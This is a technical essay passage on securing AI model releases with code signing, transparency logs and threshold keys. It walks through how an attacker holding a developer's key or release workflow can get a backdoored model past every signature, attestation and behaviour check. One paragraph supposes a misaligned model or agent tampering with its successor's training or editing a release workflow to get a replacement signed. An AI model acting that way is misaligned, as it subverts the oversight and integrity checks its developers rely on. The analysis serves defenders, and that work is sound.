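*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) was the first systematic measurement of code-signing abuse in Windows software. Of 325 signed malware samples, 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates, and 136 had malformed ones. Even malformed signatures helped attackers, because some antivirus products missed malware that carried a signature copied from a legitimate program. Those products relied on the presence of a signature without checking that it was valid, as does a model user who looks for a "signed" badge and never runs Verify.

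Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates when the paper appeared. Revocation doesn't always end the abuse. A signature can include a trusted timestamp, which proves when the file was signed, and Windows still accepts signatures timestamped before the revocation's effective date. If the authority sets that date too late, earlier signatures on malware remain valid.

*The Broken Shield* (2018), a follow-up by the same three researchers and others, found that authorities took about 171 days on average to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it appeared. If a model developer took as long to revoke a compromised key, a company that pinned only the public key and loaded the newest release every day could run a backdoored model for nearly six months.

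These figures are old, and the researchers started from known malware, so they could not say what share of all certificates attackers had abused. Since June 2023, industry rules have required software publishers to keep the keys for new code-signing certificates in hardware, which should make the keys harder to copy. Hardware storage would not have stopped the attacks on Ultralytics, TanStack and Red Hat, because the attackers made the normal release system sign for them.

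### How close attackers have come to an AI developer's keys

OpenAI had to replace signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. The first replacement followed an attack on Axios, a widely used npm package for web requests. Hackers took over the maintainer's account and published two poisoned versions. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign Mac applications downloaded and ran one of these versions. According to CPO Magazine, the poisoned versions were available for three hours, and the workflow had access to the certificate for the ChatGPT desktop app, Codex and the Atlas browser.

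OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificate. As part of its investigation, it confirmed that it had expected every notarization made with the exposed material. In notarization, Apple checks a Mac application before distribution and keeps a record. Apple's records are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own logs because an intruder in OpenAI's systems could not easily alter them. There is no such record when someone signs a model on a laptop with a bare key.

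In the later TanStack supply chain attack, a worm reached two OpenAI employees' devices and gave attackers limited access to internal code repositories, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack*. VPN Central's *OpenAI says two employee devices were hit* adds that those repositories contained signing material. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), which announced new certificates and told Mac users to update by 12 June. OpenAI again found no altered software.

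The certificates covered desktop applications, not model weights, and nobody has shown that the attackers wanted them. Axios and TanStack are general-purpose libraries that thousands of companies use. Still, twice within about two months, malware that was not aimed at a specific AI company got close enough to a leading developer's signing material that the developer replaced it. A developer that signs its models in a similar automated workflow should expect the same exposure.

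### Insiders and executives

Jia Tan spent more than a year gaining the authority to release xz, but an AI developer's own staff already have the authority to release its models. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attack the integrity of a frontier model, and nation-states as the most likely attackers overall. The two groups overlap because intelligence services recruit developers' employees.

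Engineers who train models have direct access to the weights, and their work attracts less attention than an executive's, so they are well placed to swap the files before signing. An engineer who runs the signing system could also sign a second set of files for delivery to one customer and keep it out of the official release.

Executives are harder to restrain. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews that ought to catch them. The teams that train, review and sign a model may all report to the same executive, so CoSAI's argument that attackers must compromise several parties to hide their involvement gives little reassurance here. An executive can order an exception to the release procedure without stealing anything, and the signature will then truthfully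 record that the company approved the model.

The historical precedents are Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud. They show that company leaders can conceal serious wrongdoing for years, but not that an executive has ever misused a signing system. Volkswagen is the closest match. Its cars ran official software that detected emissions tests and behaved differently outside them. This was effectively a backdoor, and a manufacturer's signature on that software would have been genuine.

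Banerjee and Aarne also consider the possibility that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, might tamper with the training of its successor. They doubt that current models are capable enough but expect that this could change soon. An agent with permission to edit a release workflow could get a replacement model signed the way the TanStack attacker got packages signed, without needing to interfere with training.

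### Has anyone replaced a signed model?

No public report appears to describe an attacker replacing a signed model. The known attacks on AI companies and their users have involved the software around models, as with Ultralytics and LiteLLM, or certificates for desktop apps.

This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since an attacker has no reason to forge a signature that nobody checks. Someone who wanted to distribute a backdoored model could much more easily upload it to a hub under a plausible name, as Mithril Security did. A successful replacement would also be hard to recognise, because the signature would verify and the model would answer normally. The company would need an independent record of the genuine digest to discover the change.

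## Why every check passes for an attacker who controls the signing chain

Verification cannot distinguish a backdoored model with a valid signature from a genuine release. The signing chain consists of every key, account, machine and rule that an attacker could use to make a verifier accept a new model, and the attacker often needs to control only one of them.

### The argument

Let *M* be a model, *s*(*M*) the manifest that lists its files and their digests, and (*sk*, *pk*) the developer's key pair.

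1. A verifier accepts *M* if and only if *M* comes with a signature σ for which Verify(*pk*, *s*(*M*), σ) = 1, where *pk* is a key the verifier trusts.
2. The result of Verify depends only on *pk*, *s*(*M*) and σ. The manifest holds file paths and digests, so the model's behaviour plays no part.
3. Verify(*pk*, *s*, Sign(*sk*, *s*)) = 1 for every statement *s*.
4. Therefore, an attacker who can obtain Sign(*sk*, *s*) for any *s* can make the verifier accept any model *M′*. The attacker hashes the files of *M′* to get *s*(*M′*), then obtains σ′ = Sign(*sk*, *s*(*M′*)).

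Every usable signature scheme has to satisfy the third premise, or the developer's own releases might fail verification. The definition of a secure scheme covers only attackers who lack *sk*, so it guarantees no protection against anyone who has it. In their threat model for Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi therefore assume that the public key infrastructure and the providers who sign models are secure.

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) tested this on a Python library of the same name, which checks a model file against a manifest before loading it. In eight staged cases, the library rejected a replacement signed with an unknown key, and rejected an unsigned one when the user required a signature. It accepted a replacement signed by someone who held the trusted key. Dhekne had predicted all eight results, so they confirm that the library works as designed but do not measure how often real attacks succeed.

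Modelstamp makes the problem worse by using a shared secret instead of a key pair. Any machine that can check a manifest also holds the secret needed to forge one, so an attacker who breaks into a serving machine gains the same power as one who holds the signing key. With public-key signatures, that attacker would find only the public key *pk*, which cannot sign manifests.

For keyless signing, Sigstore's *Threat Model* works out what an attacker gains from each part of the chain.

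| What the attacker controls | What verifiers will accept |
|---|---|
| One signer's login account | Anything that account may sign |
| The identity provider | Anything that any of its users may sign |
| The certificate authority | Anything, in any signer's name |
| The log server | Signatures made after a certificate has expired, because the attacker can change the recorded time |
| Sigstore's root of trust | Anything, and the administrators cannot recover without regaining the root |

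### Load-time checks and remote attestation

A load-time check passes because the attacker wrote the manifest by hashing the same backdoored files, so all 35 digests match. Hashing the files faster or more often would not detect the backdoor.

Remote attestation adds a second key, which belongs to the chip. When the machine loads the backdoored model, the chip accurately reports the model's digest as part of a new measurement *m′*. The verifier will accept *m′* if someone has added it to the reference values.

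The outcome therefore depends on who sets those values. If the developer distributes them in a list signed with *sk*, the attacker can sign a new list that includes *m′*. The same problem arises if the company derives them from the latest signed release.

### One replacement, check by check

Suppose the company in the running example uses nearly every defence described so far. The attacker has copied the developer's signing key and stolen a password for its hub account. On day 10 the attacker hashes the 35 backdoored files, signs the manifest on a laptop and uploads everything as the newest release. The company updates on day 30.

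| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hub, at upload | Signature with the developer's public key | Valid, so the hub shows a "signed" badge |
| Company, at download | Signature, then 35 digests with the manifest | All match |
| Provenance record | Signature, then the model's digest with the record | Match, because the attacker signed a false record with the same key |
| Digest pin | New release's signature, before the company changes the pin | Valid, so the pin now holds the backdoored model's digest |
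| Cluster admission | Signature again | Valid, so the workload starts |
| Loading | 35 digests with the manifest, and the manifest with the pin | All match |
| Remote attestation | Chip's measurement with the reference value | Match, because the company computed the value from the signed release |
| Behaviour test | Answers to benchmark questions | Normal, because no question contains the trigger |

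These eight checks are not independent, so multiplying their miss rates would understate the risk. If each missed 10% of attacks, multiplying would suggest that all eight miss only one attack in 100 million. But seven of them rely on the developer's key, so an attacker who controls that key can pass all seven. The eighth is a behaviour test, which the attacker prepared for by testing the model's behaviour before uploading it.

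If the company had required provenance records signed by a separate build platform, the attacker would have had no valid record for these files, and that check would have failed.

### A digest pin does not use the key

A machine with a digest pin *p* accepts a model only if *H*(*s*(*M*)) = *p*. This check uses no key, so the argument applies only when the company updates the model. If the company then pins any newer release with a valid signature, an attacker who holds the signing key can choose *p*.

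The company gains only the delay shown in the earlier timeline unless it also confirms the new digest another way, such as by phoning a known contact at the developer. A call protects against an attacker who has only the signing key. It may not help if the attacker put backdoored files in the release folder before they were signed, because the contact would find the backdoored files' digest listed as the official one and read it out.

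### The chip maker's key is separate

An attacker with the developer's key cannot forge a hardware report, so the company can trust the report's contents. This is useful if the reference values come from someone outside the developer's signing chain. For example, an auditor might examine each release and publish the approved measurements under their own key. The attacker's *m′* would not be on the list, so the machine would fail attestation.

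An auditor who automatically approves whatever the developer has signed adds no protection. An auditor who examines the model may still miss a backdoor, but can expose a forged release by asking the developer's staff whether they made it.

After an attack, stored reports also show which machines loaded *m′* and when, even if the attacker has altered the developer's own records.

### A hardware module prevents copying

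The attacker needs the signature Sign(*sk*, *s*(*M′*)) but not the key *sk* itself. A hardware module that holds the key will compute the signature for anyone its access rules allow. The module receives only a short statement about the model, or a digest of that statement, so it cannot check whether the model files contain a backdoor.

An attacker who misuses the module can sign only until the developer removes their access, while a copied key file can be used to sign for years. After removing access, the developer can compare the module's record of signatures with the list of releases, and may be able to keep the same key.

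CoSAI describes short-lived certificates as an emerging alternative to traditional keys, which attackers could use to sign malicious files if the keys leaked. It cites SolarWinds as an example of such a leak, but those attackers altered the product before the company signed it, so neither a short-lived certificate nor a hardware module would have stopped them.

### The company could test the model too

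The company could accept a model only if it has a valid signature and passes a test of its behaviour. This would stop a careless attacker whose model gives noticeably worse answers. It would not reliably stop a model with a backdoor activated by a secret trigger, and in some settings such a backdoor is provably undetectable from the outside.

An update also leaves the tester without a baseline. While the approved model stays the same, any difference from it is suspicious. But a new release is supposed to have different weights and give different answers, so the tester cannot tell a backdoor from an improvement by comparing it with the old one.

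Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a backdoor to prove who trained a model. The trainer plants a hidden property and keeps a secret proof of it. Anyone shown the proof can check it by running the model on two inputs, but only the trainer can feasibly produce one, even if others have all the weights.

Such a proof could identify the trainer without a signing key. But the result covers only a particular class of networks, and the basic proof can be used only once. An attacker who changes only a few of the genuine model's weights might also preserve the hidden property, in which case the trainer would prove the origin of a model that someone else had altered.

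### How signing raises the attacker's cost

Signing still makes a replacement harder because it closes some of the easiest routes. The costs in this table are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the company got the right public key from a safe source and refuses any model that fails the load-time check.

| Route to a replacement | Illustrative cost | Works without signing | Works with signing |
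|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the company's storage with a stolen password | $5,000 | Yes | No |
| Take over the developer's hub account | $20,000 | Yes | No |
| Swap the files in the developer's release folder before signing | $60,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Take over the workflow that publishes releases | $90,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the signing key, then overwrite the company's storage | $155,000 | Not needed | Yes |
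| Break into the serving machines | $200,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Recruit an employee who can approve releases | $300,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Break into the hub | $500,000 | Yes | No |

An attacker will normally take the cheapest route that works. Signing raises the cost of that route twelvefold, from $5,000 for a stolen storage password to $60,000 for tampering with the release folder.

If the developer moves its key into a hardware module and raises the cost of copying it to $2 million, the attacker's cheapest route still costs $60,000. The developer would do better to have the training workflow sign the model, as Sigstore recommends. No unsigned files would then sit in a release folder, and the cheapest route would be to take over the workflow, which costs $90,000.

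Other figures could make key theft the easiest route, for instance if the developer keeps the key in an ordinary file on the release server. But tampering before signing is probably easier, because more people and programs can usually write to a release folder than can reach a well-kept key. A key thief also has to deliver the model, whereas the developer will deliver any files slipped into its release. Spoczynski and Melara add that the complex tools used for training and optimisation give attackers many openings, while current verification checks only the finished model.

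An attacker could also try to buy a certificate. *Issued for Abuse* (2018) examines an underground trade in code-signing certificates. A certificate in another company's name would work only if the verifier trusted a commercial certificate authority and did not check the signer's name.

Whether a twelvefold increase in cost stops an attack depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne describe nation-states as having minimal budget constraints, so an extra $55,000 would hardly deter one. They expect financially motivated criminals to prefer ransomware or stealing weights anyway. Signing could well stop someone in between, such as a disgruntled former contractor who still has a storage password.

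An attacker who does not need to control exactly what the model does may also switch to poisoning public training data, which signing does not prevent.

### Stopping the attacker from signing again

The first step in Sigstore's *Don't Panic*, a guide to recovering from a compromised account, is to remove that account from the list of accepted signers. In its example, a signature from any developer on the list is enough, so an attacker with one stolen account can sign a malicious release that passes verification. Removing the account also blocks genuine releases that nobody else on the list has signed.

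The guide then recommends that the company replace whatever the attacker deployed and investigate how the compromise happened. For a single bad file, it recommends putting the digest on a blocklist, because the file's signature would otherwise still be accepted. A blocklist doesn't help much while the attacker can still sign, because they can change one unimportant weight and sign the new digest. The company therefore has to stop trusting the key first.

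If an attacker swapped a developer's files before signing but never had access to the signing key, the developer can keep the key. The developer needs to block the digest of the swapped files and secure the release process.

Replacing the signing key is not enough if the attacker still has access to the systems around it. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* reports that the Trivy project did not fully revoke the credentials exposed in an earlier incident. The attacker used the remaining credentials to rewrite version tags weeks later. Similarly, a model developer whose systems are still compromised could sign the attacker's next release with the new key.

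### Which past signatures still count

Suppose the developer has signed 20 models with the stolen key. If customers reject everything signed with it, none of the 20 will load at the next restart. If they keep accepting old signatures, they may also accept the attacker's.

A trusted timestamp offers a way to separate them. When the developer signs a release, it sends a digest of the signature to an independent timestamping service. The service adds the time *t* and signs both with its own key. After a compromise at time *c*, a verifier accepts an old release if

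- Verify(*pk*, *s*, σ) = 1,
- the timestamp is valid, and
- *t* < *c*.

A timestamp from a timestamping service shows that the signature existed by time *t*, and someone who steals the key later cannot obtain an earlier timestamp without also compromising the service. A date in the manifest does not prove when it was signed, because the attacker can sign a manifest with any date.

In a mailing-list discussion archived by Openwall (2026), a contributor proposes that each revocation include the time of the last signature known to predate the compromise. The developer would have to re-sign any later genuine releases with a new key. Sigstore similarly recommends recording the compromise time for its own keys in TUF metadata.

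Choosing the cut-off *c* is difficult. In the running example, the attacker stole the key on day 0 and published the backdoored release on day 10. Suppose the developer had published genuine releases on day −40 and day 5. A cut-off at day 0 blocks the backdoored release but also the genuine one from day 5, which the developer must then sign again. If the developer chooses day 12, when an engineer first noticed a strange log entry, the backdoored release remains valid.

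*PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) proposes a similar cut-off for website certificates, based on the first illegitimate action anyone observed. This works because a certificate must appear in a public log before it is valid, so investigators can search the log for the first false one. Without such a log, the attacker may have signed something earlier that nobody has found.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that revocation mistakes are common. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) proposed "hard revocations" because timestamped malware could stay valid on Windows after a revocation. According to Conference Intel's *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, a summary of a research talk, nearly 23% of the revocation dates in a large study were inaccurate, and stolen certificates took an average of 66 days to detect and revoke.

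For a model developer, the safest choice is usually to invalidate every signature made with the stolen key and sign the genuine releases again, because invalidating only the signatures made after a cut-off date can leave customers running a backdoor if the date is too late. Signing everything again would be hard for a company with thousands of programs on customers' computers, but a developer with 20 models has only 20 manifests to sign. The developer first has to compare each manifest with a copy that the attacker could not have altered, such as the digests that customers pinned before the theft.

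Customers also have to learn about the change. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues) reports that some computers continued to trust revoked certificates because the revocations never reached them. A company that verifies models with a bare public key has to replace that key on every machine. Keyless signing has no long-lived key to replace, and Sigstore notes that a signer who recovers their account can return to the accepted list.

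### Models and code that came from the bad release

Revoking the developer's key does not affect models that others made from the backdoored release, because a fine-tuned or quantized copy has its own digest and often a different signer. CoSAI says that a company that makes a derived model becomes a producer and should maintain the provenance claims that link the copy to its source.

With those records, an investigator can find the affected models in three steps:

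1. Start a list with the digest of the backdoored release.
2. Add every model whose provenance record names something on the list as an input.
3. Repeat the second step until it finds nothing new.

Suppose the company fine-tunes the backdoored model on day 31 and quantizes the result on day 33. The first pass of the search finds the fine-tuned model, and the second finds the quantized copy, whose record may list only the fine-tuned model as its source. The search should also cover models trained on the backdoored model's answers, if the records list them. It will miss any model without a record, probably including most quantized copies on public hubs.

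The company should rebuild its derived models from a clean base, because further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. It can reuse its own training data and scripts, as long as none of that material came from the bad model.

Replacing the models doesn't repair the work they have already done. In the running example, the backdoored model wrote a login routine with a security flaw, and the code will stay in use until someone finds the flaw. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an extreme case in 2028 in which a compromised coding agent writes most new American software for nine months. Government and industry then have to rewrite years of infrastructure because they cannot tell which code is safe.

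Their scenario starts with poisoned training data, but a replaced model would leave the same problem. The company can narrow the search with its load-time logs and hardware reports. If these records show that the backdoored model ran only from day 30 to day 40, engineers can begin with the code it wrote on those days.

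## Limiting and exposing the misuse of a signing key

Verification cannot distinguish an attacker's signature from the developer's when both use the same key. The developer can still make misuse harder with hardware modules, threshold signing and short-lived keys, and can use public logs to make unintended signatures visible.

### Keeping the key in hardware

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates a key, keeps it inside and computes signatures on request. It has no command for reading out a key marked as non-exportable, and many modules erase their keys if someone opens the case. The module may be a card in a server, a USB token or a service rented from a cloud provider.

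The module still signs for anyone its access rules allow, but model developers can use much stricter rules than most users of these devices. A payment company's module may sign thousands of messages a second, so nobody can approve each one. A developer that releases 20 models a year needs only 20 signatures, so it can keep the module switched off between releases and require two people to unlock it. It can also compare the module's audit record with its list of releases and investigate any extra signature.

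Most modules can export an encrypted backup of the key in case the device breaks. An attacker who gets the backup and the credentials for restoring it can load the key into their own module. If the module is rented from a cloud provider, whoever controls the account can usually grant signing rights to someone else.

### Requiring several keys

Threshold signing requires at least *t* of *n* key holders to take part before a verifier accepts a release. In the simplest version, which TUF uses, each holder signs the manifest with their own key. The verifier accepts the model once it has valid signatures from *t* different keys.

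Alternatively, the holders can each have a share of a single key. For *t* = 2 and *n* = 3, the key *sk* is the starting point of a line

*f*(*x*) = *sk* + *ax*,

where *a* is random and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The holders receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). One share reveals nothing about *sk*, but any two determine it. For example, *sk* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2). If *sk* is 7 and *a* is 3, the shares are 10, 13 and 16, and 2 × 10 − 13 = 7.

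The holders should never do this sum on one machine, because that machine would then have the whole key. Schnorr signatures, a common type, let them sign without rebuilding the key. The key-dependent part of the signature is *z* = *r* + *c* · *sk*, where *r* is a random number used once and *c* is a hash whose input includes the message. The first holder computes *r*₁ + 2*c* · *f*(1) and the second computes *r*₂ − *c* · *f*(2). Adding the results gives *r* + *c* · *sk*, with *r* = *r*₁ + *r*₂. Practical protocols add steps to protect against a dishonest holder. The finished signature is an ordinary one that serving machines check with one public key, but it does not show which holders took part.

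### What a threshold does to the risk

Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of compromise in a given year and that these events are independent. If the attacker needs two of three keys, the chance of success with *p* = 0.05 is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. That is roughly a seventh of the risk with a single key.

Now suppose one administrator account can reach all three machines, and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking it over. The risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 = 0.0271, or about 2.7%. The same calculation gives these results for other rules.

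| Signatures required | Keys fail independently | One account also exposes every key, with 2% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| 1 of 1 | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate where effort would help most. Moving from two of three keys to three of five barely helps while the shared account exists. Removing that account's access cuts the risk by almost three quarters and needs no new keys. A rule that accepts a signature from any one of several engineers is worse than a single key, because each added engineer gives an attacker another way to obtain a valid signature. If all three keys are required, the developer cannot sign anything after losing one.

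A threshold does little against the submission attacker if the holders don't check what they sign. Suppose the attacker has swapped the files in the release folder, and the release system sends the resulting manifest to three engineers. If all three approve it without checking it, the attacker gets three genuine signatures. At least one engineer should compare the manifest's digests with a record the training system made before the files reached the folder.

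### Signing without a long-term key

Keyless signing removes the key that an attacker could steal months later. For a model release, Sigstore's version works as follows:

1. The signing program generates a new key pair in memory. The secret key never reaches the disk.
2. The engineer logs in to an identity provider, or the release workflow asks its platform to vouch for it. The provider issues an identity token.
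3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof that it holds the secret key.
4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
5. The program signs the manifest.
6. It sends the signature, the certificate and a digest of what it signed to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures. Rekor returns a signed time and a proof that the log contains the entry.
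7. The program discards the secret key and puts the signature, certificate and proof in the bundle beside the model.

The certificate is typically valid for ten minutes. The verifier requires a valid signature, the expected identity, and a Rekor timestamp that falls within the certificate's validity period. An attacker who recovers the secret key the next day cannot use it, because Rekor would give any new signature a timestamp after the certificate expired. The model remains verifiable for years after the certificate expires.

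This method takes little time. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) proposed it for open models in *Position* and timed it on several large ones. Hashing the 263 GB repository of Llama 3.1 70B took 167 seconds, and the rest of the signing process added less than one second.

With keyless signing, an attacker needs control of a trusted identity rather than a stored signing key. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio treats a valid token as sufficient proof of identity, so someone who captures an account, workflow or identity provider can obtain new certificates for as long as their access lasts. Sigstore recommends a second login factor for every account that signs, but it cannot check through the login protocol whether an account has one, so the developer has to enforce this.

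PyPI's *Security model* warns that projects using its signed publishing process for automated releases still need to limit who can trigger it, as the TanStack attack showed. According to SLSA, developers on GitHub can currently keep the signing identity away from the build steps by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. This protects against a careless or dishonest engineer on one project, but it requires trusting whoever controls the shared workflow.

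*DiVerify* (2024) applies the idea of a threshold to logins. It requires several identity checks before a signer can get a certificate, and it limits what each signer may sign. A stolen password for one provider would no longer be enough to get a certificate. As with keys, the benefit depends on the checks being independent. If the same laptop is logged in to every provider, malware on it may be able to pass all the checks.

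Sigstore protects its root of trust with a signature threshold. Five people from different companies and academic institutions hold the root keys offline, and three of them must sign any new top-level keys. Fulcio's working key cannot have the same protection because Fulcio has to issue certificates automatically. If an attacker steals that key, the root holders can revoke it, but only after someone discovers the theft.

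### Why prevention needs a record

The designers of Google's Go programming language faced this choice when protecting programmers who download other people's code. Cox and Valsorda (2019) considered having three or five organisations run separate servers, and accepting a piece of code when a majority had signed the same digest. They rejected the idea because it would cost much more and would not reveal an attack. An intruder who took over a majority of the servers could deceive selected victims without being noticed, as long as the intruder was careful.

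They chose a transparency log instead, which is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or change any without leaving evidence. Only one organisation has to run it, and others can check its work.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

The log is a Merkle tree, like the one used for checking parts of a model. The operator periodically signs a checkpoint, which contains the number of entries in the log and the root of the tree. Clients and auditors use two kinds of proof to compare the log with a checkpoint.

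An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. It works like the partial check of a model's blocks, with the signed checkpoint supplying the trusted root. The proof needs three digests for a log of eight entries, and one more each time the log doubles. A log with 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion, therefore needs 30 digests, or 960 bytes. With a simple list of digests, the verifier would have to download the whole list, which is 34 GB.

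A consistency proof shows that entries have been added to the log but none have been changed or removed. When the log had four entries, its root was *h*₁₋₄, their combined digest. With eight, the root is *H*(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈), where *h*₅₋₈ is the combined digest of the next four. A client that remembers the old root asks for *h*₅₋₈, computes the new root and compares it with the one in the latest checkpoint. If the operator had altered the second entry in the meantime, the two would not match, and the operator could not find another value for *h*₅₋₈ that made them match. Logs whose sizes are not powers of two need a few more digests.

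An inclusion proof does not show that an entry is the newest. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* lists this among the remaining limits of current logs. An attacker could therefore serve an outdated model with a valid proof, so the company also needs the version numbers and expiry dates that TUF provides.

### Monitors

These proofs do not show whether an entry is legitimate. Someone who steals the developer's key can log a signature as easily as the developer can. Detecting such a signature requires a monitor, a program that reads new log entries and reports any that use the developer's identity.

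Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work to make Sigstore's monitor ready for production use. Developers can now run it as a ready-made GitHub workflow. As a next step, the company proposes a hosted service that would alert anyone who registers an identity, as GopherWatch already does for Go. Until such a service is common for Sigstore, each developer has to set up and maintain a monitor. In interviews for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), users praised Sigstore's log but said that monitoring it took manual effort and that it was difficult to use on networks cut off from the internet.

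Watching the log should be easier for a model developer than for a busy software project. A developer with 20 releases a year would get about 20 alerts, few enough for someone to investigate each one. The alerts should go to someone outside the release team, because an insider who signs a second model could ignore the alert about it. Logging lets other people find out that a rogue insider has released a model in the company's name, but it does not prevent the release, although Sigstore claims it does.

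A monitor also has to be configured with what to look for. Sigstore's documentation describes a monitor that finds only exact matches for an identity, with support for patterns still planned. It would not have alerted EleutherAI to a signature by the misspelled name "EleuterAI".

### Witnesses

A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log, known as a split view. It could show customers a version that lists the malicious model and show the developer's monitor one that does not. Both versions would pass every inclusion and consistency check.

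Witnesses make a split view harder to create. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes a witness as a third party that signs a checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with the ones it signed before. A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log, so running one takes few resources. Clients reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

Suppose there are *N* witnesses, and customers require *k* signatures on a checkpoint while monitors require *m*. A checkpoint that customers accept and one that monitors accept must share at least *k* + *m* − *N* witnesses. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories, so an operator needs at least that many dishonest witnesses to show customers and monitors conflicting histories (a split view). In Valsorda's example, customers require 3 of 10 signatures, so monitors must require 8 to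 ensure that a split view needs at least one dishonest witness (3 + 8 − 10 = 1). If monitors also required only 3, the operator could show each history to a different group of honest witnesses and would need no dishonest ones.

Valsorda's demonstration server requires signatures from two of three witnesses, so a dishonest log operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting histories accepted. One of the three belongs to Geomys, the firm that runs the server. In principle, Geomys could show one history to the second witness and another to the third, and sign both with its own witness. This matters little in a demonstration, but a model developer that runs its own log should not count its own witness toward the required number.

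The operator could also hide a new entry by giving monitors an old checkpoint. Valsorda's first version had this gap, and checking when the witnesses signed closes it.

Sigstore's public log does not yet give most users this protection. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced witnessing as a coming feature of the log's second version, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists it as part of that version. But according to Sigstore's *Rekor Evolution*, the public service will keep using the first version by default for the foreseeable future, so most keyless signatures go to a log that relies on its monitors to compare what they have seen.

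### When a malicious model would be noticed

Three things must be true for a log to expose a malicious model:

- The serving machine refuses any model without a valid log entry. Otherwise the attacker simply doesn't log the signature. OMS doesn't require an entry for a signature made with a bare key.
- Someone reads the log soon enough to act.
- That person knows which releases the developer intended.

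In the running example, an attacker who holds the signing key signs a backdoored release on day 10. If the company's machines require a log entry, the attacker must publish the signature before any machine will load the model. A monitor that checks every hour reports the signature the same day, and an engineer sees that there was no legitimate release on day 10. The company that updates on day 30 never loads the model, provided the warning reaches it. A company that loads the newest release every morning might still run it for a day.

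That second company can gain time by accepting only entries that are at least a few days old. If the waiting period is *w* days, the signature appears on day *r* and the company hears of the theft on day *d*, it runs the model for max(0, *d* − *r* − *w*) days. With *r* = 10, *w* = 3 and a warning on day 11, it never runs the model. The waiting period also delays genuine security fixes by three days.

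The submission attacker defeats the third condition. The developer plans a release for Friday, someone swaps the files on Thursday, and on Friday the log shows one new entry from the right workflow. The monitor reports the entry, which the engineer was expecting. Only the digest is wrong, and the engineer can't recognise that without comparing it with an earlier record. The training system should therefore log the digest of the finished weights before they go anywhere else, so that the release entry can be checked against it automatically.

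For such cases, SLSA also suggests an alert for any release from a failed workflow run, which would have exposed the malicious TanStack packages within minutes.

### Two working systems

Go's checksum database has applied these ideas to ordinary software since 2019. For each version of each public package, it logs the digest of the code it first downloaded. When a programmer adds a package, the Go tools fetch the logged digest and compare it with the digest of their own copy. If the two don't match, or if the database gives no answer, the download stops. Cox and Valsorda explain that if downloads continued without an answer, an attacker could block access to the database and make any version appear genuine.

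Package authors do not sign anything, so they have no signing keys to lose. The database defines the correct code as the code everyone else gets. Even the author cannot change a version after its digest is in the log. An attacker who takes over an author's account can still publish a new malicious version, but only in public.

A model hub could copy this design without requiring anything of the developers who upload models. It would log the name, version and digest of each upload, and the download tool would refuse files that did not match the log. With two million models, an inclusion proof would take 21 digests, or 672 bytes. Such a log would expose a hub that sent one customer different files from everyone else.

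Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, adds remote attestation. It handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too large for a phone to process. Apple enters the measurements of every production software release in a public log and publishes the software images for researchers to inspect. A phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log.

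| Condition | Go checksum database | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier insists on an entry | The Go tools stop the download | The phone withholds the request |
| Someone watches | Package authors, through alert services, and independent auditors | Outside researchers |
| The watcher can recognise a bad entry | Authors know which versions they released | Researchers can inspect the code, but only Apple knows what it meant to release |

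Apple's log covers software that users of a hosted service never see and so could not check with file signatures. But Apple also writes the software on the phone that does the checking, so users still have to trust Apple. Apple's published promise concerns code, and as with any hardware report, the measurements reveal a replaced model only if they also cover the weights. Even then, researchers who can find a backdoor by reading code have no comparable way to find one in weights.

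### Do AI developers log the weights they deploy?

As of October 2026, no major AI developer appears to publish a log of the digests of the weights behind its hosted models. The closest practices apply to downloadable models. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with a certificate chain, which doesn't require a log entry. IBM signs Granite models through an identity provider, which should leave an entry in Sigstore's log. Customers can't use either practice to check which weights a hosted service is running.

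The obstacle to public logging is that an entry reveals that a release exists and when the developer made it, which a company preparing a launch may want to hide. The digest itself is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the weights. One participant in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* supported transparency logs but worried about who could see the entries and when.

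A developer could solve part of this problem by hiding model names with a verifiable random function, a kind of keyed hash that only the key's owner can compute but anyone can check. Valsorda's server keeps email addresses out of its log this way. The timing of log entries would remain visible, and customers would need remote attestation to connect an entry with the machine answering them.

### Approval by outsiders

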